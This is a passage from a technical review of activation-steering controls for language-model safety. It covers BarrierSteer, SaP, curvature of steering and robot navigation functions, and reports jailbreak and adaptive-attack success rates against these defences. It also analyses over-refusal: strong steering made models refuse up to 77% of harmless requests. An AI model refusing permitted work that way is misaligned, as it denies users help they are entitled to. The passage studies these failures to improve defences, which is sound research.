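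Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, use feedback to decide which tokens to steer. Their controller, CLABS, has a fixed budget and becomes more likely to steer when recent tokens have fallen short of the target. Its integral term gradually forgets old errors, which limits how much it can build up but also means that it can't remove the steady-state error completely. When the error has settled, the running average equals the current error, so the integral term acts like extra proportional gain. In their formula, the remaining error is inversely proportional to

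1 − φ + g · (κp + κi)

where φ is the persistence from token to token, g is the effect of steering, and κp and κi are the two gains. With φ = 0.8, g = 0.5 and κp = 0.2, raising κi from 0 to 0.4 increases this quantity from 0.3 to 0.5 and cuts the error by 40%. Eshraghi and colleagues also derive a range of gains for which the linear model is stable, but they do not claim that the guarantee extends to real text generation.

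*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that when a steered model controls a robot, abrupt changes in steering can make the robot's movements oscillate, and that a derivative term helps to suppress this. The paper's controller also caps the steering strength, because stronger interventions made the robot worse at its task.

### Measured curvature

The step-size condition depends on curvature, which Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured in language models in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. They looked at how small changes in the steering vector affect the probability of a chosen first word, such as the "I" that opens many refusals. The second derivatives of this response form a matrix called the steering Hessian. Its eigenvectors are directions in activation space, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along each direction. Azizi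 and colleagues call the 15 directions with the largest curvature "sharp".

They tested three models on four behaviours at three layers each, or 36 combinations. The largest curvature was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest they found. The actual ratios may be higher, since a longer search in one case found flatter directions.

Steering only along the sharp part of the usual vector produced what the paper calls reversed behaviour in between 53% and 100% of inputs. These rates can overstate the effect of steering, because an input counts as reversed if the wanted first word is less likely than an unwanted one, even if that was already true before steering. Random directions gave rates of 60% to 86% in most combinations, so we can conclude little about sharp directions from a rate of 53%. The 100% rates for refusal on Llama-3.1-8B are more striking. But in a separate test, steering along the sharp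 part made the models refuse almost all harmless requests, which looks more like general disruption than a reversal of refusal.

The evidence from whole responses is stronger. The sharp part makes up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, but removing it improved the results in all 25 combinations that Azizi and colleagues tested. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of harmful requests. The full vector, which was meant to strengthen refusal, lowered this rate to 36–44%, depending on the layer. With the sharp part removed, the vector raised it to 88–98%.

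The step-size condition offers one explanation. Suppose that moving a distance t along some direction changes the loss by −t + ½ct², where c is the curvature. The move lowers the loss only if t is below 2/c, which is 2 when c is 1 but 0.02 when c is 100. A vector long enough to work along flat directions can therefore be far too long along sharp ones, even if only a small part of it points that way. So a fixed vector can overshoot even though its linear score has no maximum. Azizi and colleagues give a related explanation, that the later layers amplify sharp directions strongly and in ways that vary between inputs.

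Such uneven curvature would make it hard to find a good step size for gradient steering, because the largest curvature limits the step. If the largest curvature is 50 times the smallest, ten steps remove at most about a third of the error along the flattest direction. If it is 3,727 times the smallest, they remove about half a percent. An activation can then look stuck when it is only moving very slowly. However, these ratios describe the model's response to steering, whereas ELS and ODESteer climb learned scores that may curve quite differently.

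## SaP and BarrierSteer: stalling at a safety boundary and refusing harmless requests

ELS and ODESteer push every activation toward a better score, including activations that are already good. SaP and BarrierSteer draw a boundary around the safe activations and leave activations inside it unchanged, which avoids a lot of unnecessary steering. But an activation can stall at the boundary, and if the boundary is in the wrong place, the model may refuse requests it should answer.

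### SaP: a safe region with flat sides

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, introduced SaP, short for Safety Polytope. A polytope is a region with flat sides, like a cube or a pyramid, in any number of dimensions. SaP's polytope contains every point f that satisfies K linear constraints:

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for k = 1, …, K

Each vector φₖ is perpendicular to one side, or facet, and ξₖ is a threshold. The point f is a list of features that a small network computes from the activation h. The network applies a linear layer and then ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When Tran and colleagues ran SaP as a baseline for BarrierSteer, they used 16,384 features and 30 facets.

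The training data are texts labelled safe or unsafe. A safe text should satisfy every constraint with some margin, while an unsafe text has to break only one. As the model writes, SaP checks each new activation. If an activation breaks a constraint, SaP looks for the nearest one that breaks none. Chen and colleagues approximate this search with a few gradient steps on a penalty for the violations.

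Those steps can get trapped because they act on h rather than f. The total penalty is convex in f, since each violation is a linear function cut off at zero, so any local minimum in f would also be a global one. The ReLU between h and f destroys this convexity. Suppose a feature equals x − 1 when x is above 1 and zero otherwise, and one facet requires the feature to be at least 0.5. An activation at x = 0.5 violates this constraint, and moving it to x = 1.5 would satisfy it. But the feature is zero everywhere below x = 1, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent doesn't move the activation.

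A facet that depends on thousands of features is unlikely to be completely flat, but nobody seems to have measured how often SaP's descent stalls. In the one relevant experiment, Tran and colleagues raised the weight of the penalty from 1 to 20 on Gemma-2-9B, and the attack success rate stayed between 8.0% and 8.5%. A heavier penalty makes each step longer, so the remaining failures probably aren't due to too few steps. Flat regions could explain them, because raising the weight has no effect where the penalty's gradient is zero, but so could facets in the wrong place. Tran and colleagues suspect both the linear facets and the difficulty of the optimisation.

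Thirty facets may also be more than necessary. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, trained a separate set of facets for each kind of harm, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation with a few active features. Two facets worked best for 12 of 14 kinds of harm on Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers tested only whether the facets classify text correctly, not whether steering with them works.

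### BarrierSteer's correction

BarrierSteer replaces the facets with nonlinear barrier functions, which are neural networks with five layers, and replaces the descent with a formula. It starts from the model's own motion, v = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, the difference between the activations at the current and previous tokens. Let b be the barrier and g its gradient at hₜ. BarrierSteer looks for the motion u that is closest to v and satisfies

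g · u + αb(hₜ) ≥ 0

This is the condition that Singletary and colleagues used for their drone, and α is the steering strength.

With one barrier, the solution takes a few lines. If v already satisfies the condition, u = v. If not, the shortest repair runs straight along g, because any sideways part would add length without changing g · u. So u = v + μg for some number μ. The condition must then hold with equality, since a larger μ would change the motion more than necessary:

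g · v + μ|g|² + αb(hₜ) = 0

μ = −(g · v + αb(hₜ)) / |g|²

BarrierSteer sets the new activation to hₜ₋₁ + u, which equals hₜ + μg. This is one gradient step per token, and the formula determines its size. On Qwen2-1.5B, BarrierSteer takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 for SaP's 100 descent steps.

For a linear barrier, the new activation has the barrier value

b(new) = b(hₜ₋₁) − αb(hₜ)

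Suppose the previous activation was safe, at 0.3, and the model's next one would be unsafe, at −5. With α = 0.01, the corrected activation is at 0.35. Most of the correction cancels the move toward danger, and α adds only 0.05. This may be why even α = 0.001 cut the attack success rate on Qwen2-1.5B from 23.9% to 0.2%. With α = 1, the corrected activation is at 5.3, slightly farther inside the boundary than the uncorrected one would have been outside it.

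If the previous activation was already unsafe, a low α makes little progress. For example, if the previous activation is at −4 and the next is at −5, α = 0.01 gives −3.95. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one correction may leave the activation outside the safe set. Their proof that the violation shrinks exponentially assumes continuous motion from hₜ, but the algorithm makes a single jump from hₜ₋₁.

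Dividing by |g|² also makes BarrierSteer take longer steps where its barrier is nearly flat, whereas ELS slows down where its energy is nearly flat. For example, the barrier b(x) = x³ − 1 has its boundary at x = 1. At x = 0.1, the slope is only 0.03, so if the model's own motion is zero and α = 1, the correction moves the activation to about 33. The activation is then safe according to b, but it is probably far from any activation the model normally produces.

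### Where the motion shrinks to zero

Suppose a robot is at distance d inside a straight boundary, moving directly toward it at speed s. Let b = d, so that g has length 1. The condition then limits the approach speed to αd. If s exceeds this limit, the corrected speed is αd, which falls as the robot gets closer. At the boundary d is zero, so the corrected speed is zero, however large s is. In the formula, v = −sg and b = 0 give μ = s, so u = −sg + sg = 0.

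If the robot approaches at an angle, it loses only the part of its motion that points toward the boundary. At the boundary, a motion of 3 toward it and 1 along it becomes 0 toward it and 1 along it, so the robot slides along the boundary. It stops only where its own motion points straight out of the safe set.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, proved that this is the only way such a controller can create an unwanted resting point. They start with a controller that would reach its goal from anywhere if there were no obstacles, and add the smallest correction that keeps the system safe. Every unwanted resting point lies on the boundary, and its location depends on neither α nor the barrier function used to describe the safe set, so tuning α cannot remove it. For a bounded obstacle in the plane, they found that saddles outnumber the other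 unwanted resting points by one, so there is always at least one saddle.

A saddle usually only delays a robot, but some of these points are stable. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, proved that this can happen even with a linear system and one convex unsafe set. Their robot can move in any direction, its goal is at (0, 0), and a circular obstacle of radius 1.5 has its centre at (0, 3). The controller tries to lower a goal function,

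V(x, y) = 3x² + ½y²

subject to the barrier condition. At the top of the obstacle, (0, 4.5), V pulls straight down into the obstacle, so the robot stops.

If the robot is moved a small distance x sideways along the circle, its height falls by about x²/3. This lowers the second term of V by 1.5x², but the first term rises by 3x². V therefore rises by 1.5x², and the controller moves the robot back to the top. If the goal function had been ½x² + ½y², the first term would have risen by only 0.5x², and the point would have been a saddle, as it is for a round obstacle in Khatib's field. The general condition of Reis and colleagues compares the curvature of the goal function with that of the barrier in the same way. In their simulation, even a robot that started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, failed to reach the goal.

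### Repairs for robots

Reis and colleagues removed the resting point by letting the controller rotate the goal function about the goal. An added constraint keeps the pull toward the goal from lining up with the barrier's gradient near the obstacle. The goal function must not be round, because rotating a round function doesn't change it. In *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) object that this method assumes without proof that the controller can always satisfy all its constraints at once.

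This kind of controller treats the goal as a soft requirement, so it can also have unwanted resting points inside the safe set. Tan and Dimarogonas found that giving more weight to reaching the goal moves these interior points closer to it but can leave those on the boundary in place. In one example, with an obstacle of radius 2 centred at (0, 4), the point (0, 6) remains at any weight, although only one of the simulated paths ended there. Their repair starts with a controller that already reaches the goal and then corrects its motion. This removes all the unwanted points inside the safe set and one type on the boundary.

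Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, extend the analysis to several barriers. They call a goal function compatible with a set of barriers if the goal is the only stable resting point. For quadratic functions and certain kinds of systems, they show how to compute a compatible goal function from an incompatible one and switch to it when needed. Their theory assumes that the unsafe sets do not overlap. They also warn that disturbing the constraints to free a stuck system can push it out of the safe set.

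### How far the theorems apply to BarrierSteer

| | Robot theorems | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition | Same |
| Goal | Known point inside the safe set | None |
| Original motion | Fixed function of position | Depends on the whole text so far |
| Time | Continuous | One jump per token |
| Barrier | Known, with a usable gradient at the boundary | Learned, and its gradient may vanish |

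The formula for a single correction is the same for robots and language models, so a language model's motion can also vanish at a boundary. But the stability theorems, which describe where a system ends up over time, do not apply to language models because they require motion that depends only on position. The repairs do not transfer either, because they require a goal function to rotate or reshape, and a language model has none.

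A complete stall also requires nearly all the motion to point at the boundary. In Qwen2-1.5B's 1,536 dimensions, a random motion typically has only about 1/39 of its length along any given direction, so a correction would leave it almost unchanged, though real motions aren't random. If the corrected activation stayed almost the same for several tokens, the later layers would receive nearly the same input each time, and the model might repeat itself. An easy way to check for a stall would be to measure how far corrected activations move from token to token.

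Robots also have a guarantee that BarrierSteer lacks. Tan and Dimarogonas prove that no resting point lies outside the safe set, but their proof assumes a valid barrier, meaning that some motion always satisfies the condition. If g is zero at an unsafe activation, the condition becomes αb ≥ 0, which no motion can satisfy. BarrierSteer's training loss does not rule this out, because it only checks the barrier's sign at labelled activations, with a margin for the unsafe ones.

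### Merged barriers and closed corridors

BarrierSteer's main experiments use four barriers, and an activation should satisfy them all. Solving for all the conditions at once takes longer, so Tran and colleagues usually merge the barriers into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) · ln(e^(−κb₁(h)) + e^(−κb₂(h)) + …)

B is a smooth approximation of the lowest barrier value, and a larger κ brings it closer to that value. B is always a little below the lowest value, so if B is at least zero, every barrier is satisfied. This safety margin can exclude safe regions.

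Take two walls facing each other, with a corridor of width w between them. At a distance x from one wall, the barriers are b₁ = x and b₂ = w − x. Both equal w/2 at the centre, so

B = −(1/κ) · ln(2e^(−κw/2)) = w/2 − ln(2)/κ

The corridor is closed if this quantity is negative. At κ = 100, the value used in the main experiments, corridors narrower than about 0.014 are closed. This is a milder version of the doorway problem that Koren and Borenstein described.

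At the centre of a closed corridor, B is negative, and it has no slope because the gradients of the two barriers also cancel there. Close to the centre, the slope is tiny, so the formula gives a huge correction. In a corridor 0.01 wide, with α = 1 and no motion from the model itself, an activation 0.0001 from the centre would move by about 0.19. This would take it far beyond the opposite wall, although it satisfied both barriers where it started.

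Whether this can happen depends on what triggers steering. In Tran and colleagues' pseudocode, BarrierSteer acts only if at least one individual barrier is negative, so it would leave this activation unchanged. Elsewhere they write that it acts when the merged barrier violates its condition, which would send the activation through the wall.

Conflicting constraints cause trouble under either rule. With b₁ = x − 1 and b₂ = −x − 1, no value of x is safe. At x = 0 both barriers are −1 and their gradients cancel, so the merged barrier gives no direction. Adding a second dimension can make a safe point reachable. If b₁ = x + 0.1y − 1 and b₂ = −x + 0.1y − 1, the merged gradient at (0, 0) is small and points along y, and the activation becomes safe at y = 10. Because the gradient is small, the formula takes a long step, which reaches y ≈ 10 in one correction if α = 1.

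The gradients of linear barriers in 1,536 dimensions are very unlikely to cancel exactly by accident. Exact cancellation requires one gradient to be a linear combination of the others, and a few vectors in that many dimensions are almost always linearly independent. A designer could deliberately create a near-conflict, for example by combining a barrier against harmful answers with one against refusals. The four barriers in the main experiments are less likely to conflict because joint training encourages every safe example to satisfy all of them.

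### What merging fourteen barriers did

Tran and colleagues also trained 14 barriers separately, one for each kind of harm, and merged them on Qwen2-1.5B. Without steering, 22.8% of responses were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and merging all 14 reduced it to 0.86%. When BarrierSteer corrected only the two most violated barriers at each token, 10.6% of responses were harmful, more than with a typical single barrier. Solving for all 14 at once gave 1.8%, so conflicts between barriers probably rarely prevented a solution.

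The merged result used κ = 0.01, which makes the safety margin very large. With 14 barriers, the merged barrier B cannot reach zero unless their average value is at least ln(14)/0.01, or about 264, but training only requires safe examples to have values of zero or more. If typical values are around 1, B is negative practically everywhere, and each correction is extremely large at α = 1, the strength used in this experiment.

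Tran and colleagues explain the choice of κ differently, saying that a low κ gives weight to all the barriers while a high one concentrates on the most violated. Harmful responses rose to 7.6% at κ = 50. Both explanations fit this result, but the team reported only the share of harmful responses in this experiment, so a model that refused everything or wrote nonsense would also have scored well.

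An experiment on Gemma-2-9B suggests that the margin matters. Lowering κ from 100 to 1 with α = 0.2 left the attack success rate at zero but cut the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 71.0% to 44.3%. With four barriers, this change in κ raises the margin's upper bound from 0.014 to 1.4.

### Results on four models

Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on responses to prompts about 320 harmful behaviours and tested them on 80 others. They measured over-refusal on 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Adaptive attacks adjust to the defended model.

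| Model | Attack success: unsteered → SaP → BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack success: unsteered → BarrierSteer | Over-refusal: unsteered → BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 8.0% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 23.9% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 6.9% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 5.4% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% |

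These strong results come from more than detecting unsafe activations. When the same barriers on Gemma-2-9B were used only to decide when to add a fixed vector, the attack success rate was still 18.2%.

The adaptive-attack result on Gemma-2-9B is much less certain than it looks, because its standard deviation over repeated runs is 23 percentage points. At other strengths, the average attack success rate ranged from 64% to 73% with no clear trend, so BarrierSteer may have given this model little protection. Tran and colleagues state that the main results used α = 0.01, but the figures for the three larger models match their separate runs at α = 0.1. At 0.01, adaptive attacks succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma-2-9B and 61% on Ministral-8B.

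Qwen2-1.5B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, also fell by about half, from 24.9% to 13.0%. The barriers probably did not cause the drop, because the score was about the same at the weakest strength tested, and three other methods, including SaP and a fixed steering vector, also lowered it to between 12% and 13%. Such different methods are unlikely to lower the score by the same amount, so the cause may be something common to the tests or the steering code.

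### Over-refusal as an unreachable goal

Over-refusal may be like a robot's failure to reach a goal that lies too close to an obstacle. If so, stronger steering should make the model refuse more harmless questions about dangerous subjects even after it has stopped giving harmful answers.

Tran and colleagues' tests of steering strength on Qwen2-1.5B show this pattern. The table gives results for the merged barrier and for the version that corrects only the two most violated barriers, but the attack success rates are for the merged barrier.

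| α | Attack success | Over-refusal, merged | MMLU, merged | Over-refusal, two barriers | MMLU, two barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 28.0% | 55.7% | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 30.3% | 55.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 49.6% | 55.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 69.7% | 43.6% | 70.2% | 54.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 74.3% | 54.3% |

Raising the merged barrier from its weakest strength to its strongest increased over-refusal from 28.0% to 76.9%. The attack success rate was already near zero at the weakest strength, but the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 57% to 3%. Most of the increase in over-refusal came between strengths 0.01 and 0.1, where the adaptive attack success rate fell from 25% to 13%.

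The comparison with the robot is inexact, however. Khatib's repulsion acts while the robot is still outside the obstacle, so it can push the robot away from a safe goal even when the map is perfect. BarrierSteer, at least in its pseudocode, acts only when a barrier is violated, so it can push the model away from a useful answer only if the learned boundary wrongly places some activation on the way to that answer on the unsafe side.

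Several other explanations could account for the refusals:

- Strong steering may damage the model in general. MMLU fell by 18 points with the merged barrier, and most of its questions have nothing to do with danger. But with two barriers, over-refusal rose almost as much while MMLU fell by only 1.4 points, so general damage can't be the whole explanation.
- The barriers may have learned that refusing is safe, rather than that harm is unsafe. All the training prompts sought harmful behaviour, so many of the safe responses were presumably refusals. Steering would then push the model toward refusing any request that triggers it. MMLU could miss this, because test software usually just compares the probabilities of the answer options, and a model inclined to refuse can still favour the right one.
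- The correction may overshoot. By the formula for a linear barrier, an activation at −5 that follows one at 0.3 ends up at 0.8 when α = 0.1 and at 5.3 when α = 1. If refusals lie deep inside the safe region, a stronger correction is more likely to reach them.

The last two explanations are compatible, and they fit the differences between models better than crowding near an obstacle does. On Gemma-2-9B, over-refusal stayed between 32% and 35% at every strength. On Ministral-8B it averaged 68% at α = 0.2, with a standard deviation of 24 points over repeated runs. The model and the test questions were the same in each run, so the spread suggests that over-refusal depends heavily on the boundary each training run produces.

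Measuring the barrier values for harmless questions that the unsteered model answers well would help separate these explanations. If the values are positive throughout the answer but the model still refuses when steered, the likely cause is the merged barrier's safety margin. If they are negative, the boundary is in the wrong place, and better training examples, such as ordinary answers to harmless questions about dangerous subjects, should help more than a better controller. Testing plainly harmless requests as well would show whether refusals occur only near the boundary.

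## Navigation functions: a landscape with a single minimum

A navigation function is a potential designed to have only one minimum, at the goal, whereas the repairs for CBF controllers try to free a controller that can get stuck. In *Exact robot navigation by means of potential functions*, Koditschek (1987) argued that such a potential exists for any fixed obstacles in a bounded part of the plane. In *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, Rimon and Koditschek (1988) gave a formula for round obstacles in any number of dimensions. This formula removes the traps in Khatib's field, but only for a robot with a perfect map.

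### The four conditions

A robot's free space is everything inside an outer wall except the obstacles. A navigation function φ gives every point of the free space a value between 0 and 1 and meets four conditions:

- It is smooth, so it has a gradient and a curvature everywhere.
- It is polar, which means that it has exactly one minimum, at the goal.
- It is a Morse function, which means that none of its principal curvatures is zero at a critical point. This rules out flat spots such as x = 0 on the curve x³. LaValle (2020), in *8.4.4.3 Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek*, gives the example of a plateau, where a robot would have no way to choose a direction.
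- It is admissible, which means that it equals 1 on every wall and obstacle surface and is lower everywhere else. A robot that starts in the free space and only moves downhill therefore never reaches a surface.

Khatib's repulsion also prevents collisions, but it requires unlimited force near an obstacle, which no motor can supply. Rimon and Koditschek capped the height of a navigation function at 1 so that a robot with mass would also avoid collisions when its motors follow the gradient and damp its motion.

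### The formula for round obstacles

Let γ be the squared distance from the robot to the goal. Each round obstacle has a function β that equals the squared distance to its centre minus its squared radius, so β is zero on the surface and positive outside. The outer wall, a large sphere around everything, has a similar function that is positive inside. Multiplying all these functions together gives β(x), and the formula is

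φ(x) = γ(x) / (γ(x)ᵏ + β(x))^(1/k)

At the goal, γ is zero, so φ is zero. On any surface, β is zero, so φ = γ/γ = 1. This leaves only the number k to choose.

Away from the goal, critical points occur where

k · β · ∇γ = γ · ∇β

In open space β is not small, so for a large k the left side is too big to equal the right. Raising k therefore moves all the unwanted critical points toward the surfaces of the obstacles. Very close to one obstacle, the others have little effect, so a round obstacle that does not cover the goal produces a saddle, as in Khatib's field. Rimon and Koditschek used this argument to prove that if the goal lies in open space and the obstacles touch neither each other nor the outer wall, there is some number N such that φ is a navigation function for every k ≥ N. With a high enough k, a robot can get through even the narrow doorway that stopped Koren and Borenstein's robot.

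In one example, the outer circle has radius 5 and is centred at (0, 0), the goal is at (−4, 0), and an obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (−2, 0). The table shows where φ has a critical point on the far side of the obstacle from the goal.

| k | Distance from the obstacle's surface | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04 | Local minimum |
| 2 | 1.56 | Saddle |
| 5 | 0.40 | Saddle |
| 10 | 0.17 | Saddle |

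At k = 1, the repulsion from the obstacle and the outer wall reaches far enough to form a basin in the open area between them, which traps any robot that starts there. This basin disappears at k = 2.

A large k makes the landscape nearly flat far from the goal. At (4, 0), φ is about 0.964 when k = 2, but when k = 10 it is within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of 1, so ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to 1. A controller can avoid this problem by computing only the direction of the gradient and moving at a fixed speed. Paternain and colleagues do this in a procedure that also finds k. The robot starts with a low k, and whenever it gets stuck, it raises k by one, moves to a random nearby point and tries again.

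### Why a few starting points still fail

A function with a single minimum has at least as many saddles as there are obstacles, whatever its formula. This is because, for a Morse function in the plane that is highest on all the boundaries, the number of minima minus saddles plus maxima is always 1 minus the number of obstacles. The example has one obstacle, so this total is 0, with two minima and two saddles at k = 1 and one of each at k = 2.

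Rimon and Koditschek point out that no smooth rule for choosing a direction can bring a robot to the goal from every starting point. Some robots that start behind an obstacle pass it on the left and others on the right, so a robot that starts somewhere between them must do neither.

In n dimensions, with k high enough, φ rises along only one principal direction at each of these saddles and falls along the other n − 1. The starting points that lead to such a saddle form a curve, and a random start has zero probability of lying on it. A robot is therefore guaranteed to reach the goal from almost every start, but with no limit on how long it may take.

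### Obstacles of other shapes

A smooth, reversible change of coordinates can't create or remove a critical point. Koditschek and Rimon (1990), in *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary*, used this fact to extend the formula to spaces that can be stretched until all their obstacles are round. They computed φ in the stretched space and gave each original point the value of its counterpart.

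This first worked for star-shaped obstacles, in which a straight line from some central point can reach every part without leaving the obstacle. *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces* (Rimon and Koditschek, 1990) then allowed obstacles made of several overlapping stars, as long as the overlaps form no closed loop. A U-shaped trap is one such obstacle, because it consists of three overlapping bars. The method still needs a perfect map, and in the worst case the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of ways the robot can move. LaValle considers it difficult to apply correctly to complicated, high-dimensional problems.

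Koditschek and Rimon also note that earlier work by Stephen Smale guarantees that a smooth navigation function exists on any smooth space. This result is much broader than their construction, but it provides no formula. A navigation function could therefore exist for a steering method even when their construction doesn't apply.

### Harmonic potentials

Connolly, Burns and Weiss (1990), in *Path Planning Using Laplace's Equation*, avoided local minima in another way, by using a harmonic function as the potential. The second derivatives of a harmonic function along the coordinate axes add up to zero at every point. If the function curves upward in one direction, it has to curve downward in another, so it can't have a local minimum inside the free space. Connolly and colleagues fixed the potential at 1 on the obstacles and 0 at the goal, then computed the rest on a grid by repeatedly replacing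 each cell's value with the average of its neighbours, because a cell that equals this average can't be lower than all of them.

The method works for obstacles of any shape and for several goals at once. A maze with two goals on a grid of 55 by 44 cells took 639 rounds of averaging. But if an obstacle or a goal moves, the computation has to start again. The fields of the obstacles also cannot be computed separately and added up, because a strong enough goal could then pull the robot through a wall.

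Numerical precision is another problem. In a long corridor with the potential fixed at 1 on both walls, the difference between the potential in the middle and at the walls shrinks about 23-fold with every corridor width of distance from the goal. After 12 widths it is around 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero, leaving the potential flat. Connolly and colleagues needed up to 80 bits per grid cell to remove these flat areas, and no such grid is possible in activation space.

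A value function for text has a similar property, however, because the Bellman equation also sets each value to an average. If a value function satisfied this equation exactly, some next token would always lead to a state at least as good as the current one, so choosing tokens by their value could never get stuck. RE-Control doesn't have this guarantee because its learned value function satisfies the equation only approximately, and its gradient steps move between activations that may not correspond to any next token.

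### Unknown goals and imperfect measurements

Paternain and colleagues allowed any strongly convex function, one that curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction, in place of the squared distance to the goal. A robot can then climb a wooded hill, for example, by sensing its altitude and the slope, without knowing where the top is. If the function's minimum value is not zero, the robot may stop slightly to one side of the goal, but raising k brings it as close as desired.

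For obstacles shaped like ellipses or ellipsoids, the method is guaranteed to work for a large enough k if

(curvature ratio of the attraction) × (curvature ratio of the obstacle) < 1 + d/r

Each ratio is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, d is the distance from the obstacle's centre to the goal, and r is half the length of the obstacle's longest axis. If the attraction and the obstacle are perfectly round, both ratios are 1 and the condition always holds. An ellipse's ratio is the square of its elongation, so an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide has a ratio of 100. Even with a perfectly round attraction, the guarantee then requires d to be more than 99 times r.

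In one example, Paternain and colleagues put a circle of radius 2 at a distance of 4 from the goal, so the right side of the condition is 3. With an attraction whose ratio was also 3, the robot got stuck behind the circle. When they moved the circle to the axis along which the attraction was steeper, the robot reached the goal although the condition still failed. In their simulations of randomly placed ellipses, 99% of runs succeeded despite breaking the condition. Closer obstacles required a larger k. When their centres were about 20 units apart, k = 2 was enough, but at 6 units the robot needed k = 15.

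The robot can also add obstacles to the formula as it comes across them, provided that it knows an obstacle's complete shape once it is near, for example by fitting a circle to the visible side of a tree trunk. *Stochastic Artificial Potentials for Online Safe Navigation* (Paternain and Ribeiro, 2017) extended the theory to noisy sensors. Under the same conditions on shape, the robot reaches the goal without a collision with probability one if the errors in the gradient average out to zero and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. If the errors do not average out, the result still holds provided that they are small near the saddles. The true gradient almost vanishes there, so even a small persistent error can determine where the robot goes.

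### Which assumptions hold for activations

Steering methods have no map of the unsafe activations, only a classifier trained on labelled text. The results for noisy sensors help little, because a classifier's errors are a bias that repeats whenever it is given the same activation. Nobody can check whether this bias is small near the saddles without knowing the true landscape. This rules out the construction, since a formula based on the wrong map could have its single minimum at a harmful activation. The theorem is not ruled out, so a navigation function may still exist for the activations that really are safe.

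Unsafe activations also probably don't form separate regions of a simple shape. This again affects only the construction, and the simplest classifiers avoid the problem because they treat everything on one side of a flat boundary as unsafe. That boundary is then part of the outer wall, so the safe set has no holes and a navigation function for it needs no saddle.

The assumption of a single goal fails more seriously. ELS needs two valleys, one for refusals and one for answers. A navigation function would keep only one and send almost every activation there, so the model would refuse nearly everything or answer nearly everything. The original theorem is therefore no use here, but steering needs only a weaker property, that every minimum is a good state. Harmonic potentials with several goals have this property.

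If the safe set consists of disconnected pieces, the theorem fails. A navigation function equals 1 on the boundary of each piece and is lower inside, so every piece contains a minimum. Rimon and Koditschek call the assumption of a connected space unrealistic even for robots. A classifier can be highly accurate on labelled examples whether or not its safe set is connected. An activation could jump between pieces, but the gradient does not indicate where to jump.

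Finally, the theorem assumes that the robot follows the gradient for the whole journey. Most steering methods take only a few steps before the model moves on to the next token and a new activation, so the convergence guarantee does not apply to them.

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* reviews steering methods based on control theory. It covers value functions, projections onto safe sets, barriers and PID controllers, but no navigation function trained for a language model. Some of these methods still avoid false minima by restricting the problem, as Rimon and Koditschek did with round obstacles.

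### Linear constraints with exact corrections

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, restrict the safe set to one side of a flat boundary, or to the space between two parallel ones. At each layer they train a linear probe, which estimates the probability that the text is toxic as σ(w · x), where x is the activation, w is a learned vector and σ is the sigmoid. The user sets a maximum probability p. If the estimate is higher, LiSeCo adds the shortest vector that brings it down to p:

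θ = (ln(p/(1 − p)) − w · x) / |w|² × w

Suppose w has length 2 and w · x is 2, so the estimated probability is 88%. To bring it down to 10%, w · x has to fall to −2.2. The formula gives θ = −1.05w, which lowers w · x by 4.2. The correction reaches its target in one step from any starting point, so it can't get trapped.

The guarantee covers only the probe's estimate. It would also cover the text if, for every possible activation, the probe's estimate matched the toxicity of what the model went on to generate. Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge that this is rarely true. An earlier version of the work, *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, describes the guarantee as holding "in-probability".

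In their experiments on three models, the corrected activations always landed in the chosen range. Lowering the limit steadily reduced toxic and negative text but never eliminated it. Since the activations had all reached their targets, the remaining toxic text must have had causes other than trapping, such as errors in the probe, which was about 90% accurate on toxicity.

Steering from English to Spanish worked better. The estimated probability that the output was Spanish averaged 0.99 for Llama and Mistral, and 0.91 for Gemma. On requests for computer code, which were unlike the training data, it fell to 0.29 for Gemma, which often wrote in another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese. The probe had learned to separate English from Spanish, so it could plausibly classify French as Spanish. LiSeCo also worked less well when the text already had the unwanted property, and it sometimes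 took several tokens to have an effect.

The main limitation of a flat boundary is that it can represent "not toxic" but not a rule that depends on the request, such as the one ELS is meant to learn.

### Planning on a linear model of the network

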